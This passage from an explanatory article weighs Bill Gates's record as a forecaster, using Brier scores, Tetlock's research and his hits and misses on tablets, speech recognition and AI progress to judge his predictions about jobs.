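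Perhaps his best forecast was the one he built Microsoft on. In the mid-1970s he and Paul Allen reasoned that if chips kept improving exponentially, computing would become almost free and software would be worth selling. Gates left Harvard to act on that forecast. Even this example is subject to selection bias, since the public asks him about the future partly because the bet paid off. He told Collison that about 30 early personal computer companies are now forgotten. Their founders made much the same forecast about computers, but people don't ask them for predictions about jobs.

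### What a fair test would need

Gates's accuracy as a forecaster varies widely from one list of his predictions to another. He gets none of seven fully right in Tom's Guide, 15 out of 15 on Kirjonen's list, and 77 percent in loveMONEY's *23 predictions Bill Gates got right, and 7 he got wrong*.

To judge Gates's record fairly, a researcher would have to collect every forecast he made in some period before checking any of the results. Suppose one person gets 160 of 200 forecasts right and another gets 60 of 200 right. A journalist could write an article about seven misses by either of them, and readers couldn't tell which was the better forecaster. The researcher would also need a rule for repeated forecasts. Gates's 18 dates for speech recognition could count as 18 errors or as one error that he was slow to correct.

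Gates's trade fair speech of November 2001 provides a small but useful sample of his forecasts, because Microsoft published them together before anyone knew the results. Besides the tablet forecast, he predicted that three-quarters of American homes would have a PC by 2010, and that spending on e-commerce would grow at least thirtyfold in ten years. About 77 percent of American households had a computer in 2010, so he was right. American online retail sales grew only about sixfold. Counting the tablet forecast, he had one success and two failures, though he might do better on a wider measure of e-commerce.

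Each forecast also needs an outcome that both sides would recognise, which "solved" didn't provide for spam, and a date. Finally, it needs a probability, because a person who is 60 percent sure shouldn't lose as much credit for a miss as one who is certain. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

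(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Gates attached no probabilities to his forecasts, so those below are invented.

| Probability given to both forecasts | Tablets win by 2006 (didn't happen) | PCs in three-quarters of homes by 2010 (happened) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 60 percent | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.26 |
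| 50 percent | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

"I predict" could mean that Gates was 90 percent sure of both predictions or only 60 percent sure. If he was 90 percent sure, he did much worse than somebody who knew nothing and said 50 percent each time, and if he was 60 percent sure, he did about as well.

A score also means little without a comparison, since some questions are much easier than others. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock made such comparisons using more than 80,000 probability estimates, collected over about two decades from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average the experts barely beat chance, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends did better. The experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who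 drew on many and changed their minds readily.

Gates wasn't in the study, and a programmer judging software may do better than a political scientist judging elections. But the finding about famous experts is a good reason not to treat his fame as evidence.

### His forecasts about AI

Gates's forecasts about AI are the most relevant to his claims about jobs, and they have usually been too cautious. In *The Road Ahead* he thought it unlikely that programs would recreate even "some elements of human intelligence" in his lifetime. He noted that every earlier prediction of major advances in AI had been too optimistic. By 2025 he called AI the biggest technological advance of his lifetime.

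He made a similar mistake over a much shorter period in 2022, when he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam. He later wrote that he had expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months.

The following February, Gates thought ChatGPT was not yet a risk to people's livelihoods, as Fortune (2023) reported. That was a judgement about the present, and the employment studies give little reason to doubt it. He made a bolder prediction in the autumn of 2023, when he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he knew that many good people at OpenAI disagreed, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he admitted that he could be wrong.

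Gates was wrong to predict that GPT-5 would be little better than GPT-4. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had one of a little over two hours. The forecast looked better when GPT-5 launched than it does now, and Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too* recalled it when describing the launch as "(arguably) lackluster". Many users were disappointed because OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4, which made the last step seem small, but Gates's forecast was about the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

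One could defend Gates on a narrow claim about technique, because much of the improvement came from training models to reason through problems step by step, and less from making the same kind of model bigger. But that distinction doesn't matter to an employer deciding whether to replace a clerk.

Gates's second forecast in the same interview has held up well. BizPac Review's *Bill Gates predicts generative AI likely won't increase skills anymore* (2023) reported that he expected AI to become much more accurate and much cheaper within two to five years, making new, reliable applications possible. Coding agents, one such application, arrived near the start of that period.

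Gates's mistake in 2023 looks ordinary, because many others also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments for the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They said 2.3 percent, and specialists in AI said 8.6 percent. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025, which gives the forecasters a Brier score of 0.95 on that question and the specialists 0.84.

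It is too early to judge his more recent predictions. On Jimmy Fallon's show, he predicted that people won't be needed for most things by 2035. He also expects robots to start competing for some construction work by 2030, but testing that prediction will require a definition of "competing".

Gates's old mistakes about speech and passwords concern different things from his mistakes about AI. The old ones might seem to suggest that he is now exaggerating how fast AI will change work, while those about AI suggest that he is understating it. With AI, he misjudged what the technology would be able to do. His speech forecasts failed partly because few people want to dictate in a shared office, however accurate the software is. Spam persisted partly because thousands of companies would have had to agree on a new way to send e-mail. GeekWire similarly found that most of the misses in *The Road Ahead*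 were about human behaviour.

Gates was also selling something in most of the earlier cases, which gave him a strong incentive to promise it soon. People have taken up chatbots far faster than they took up tablets, so he may not overestimate the speed of adoption this time. But his forecast for jobs depends both on what AI can do and on how quickly employers reorganise work around it. If he errs as he has before, AI will be able to do many office jobs sooner than he expects, but employers will be slower to hand them over than he predicts.
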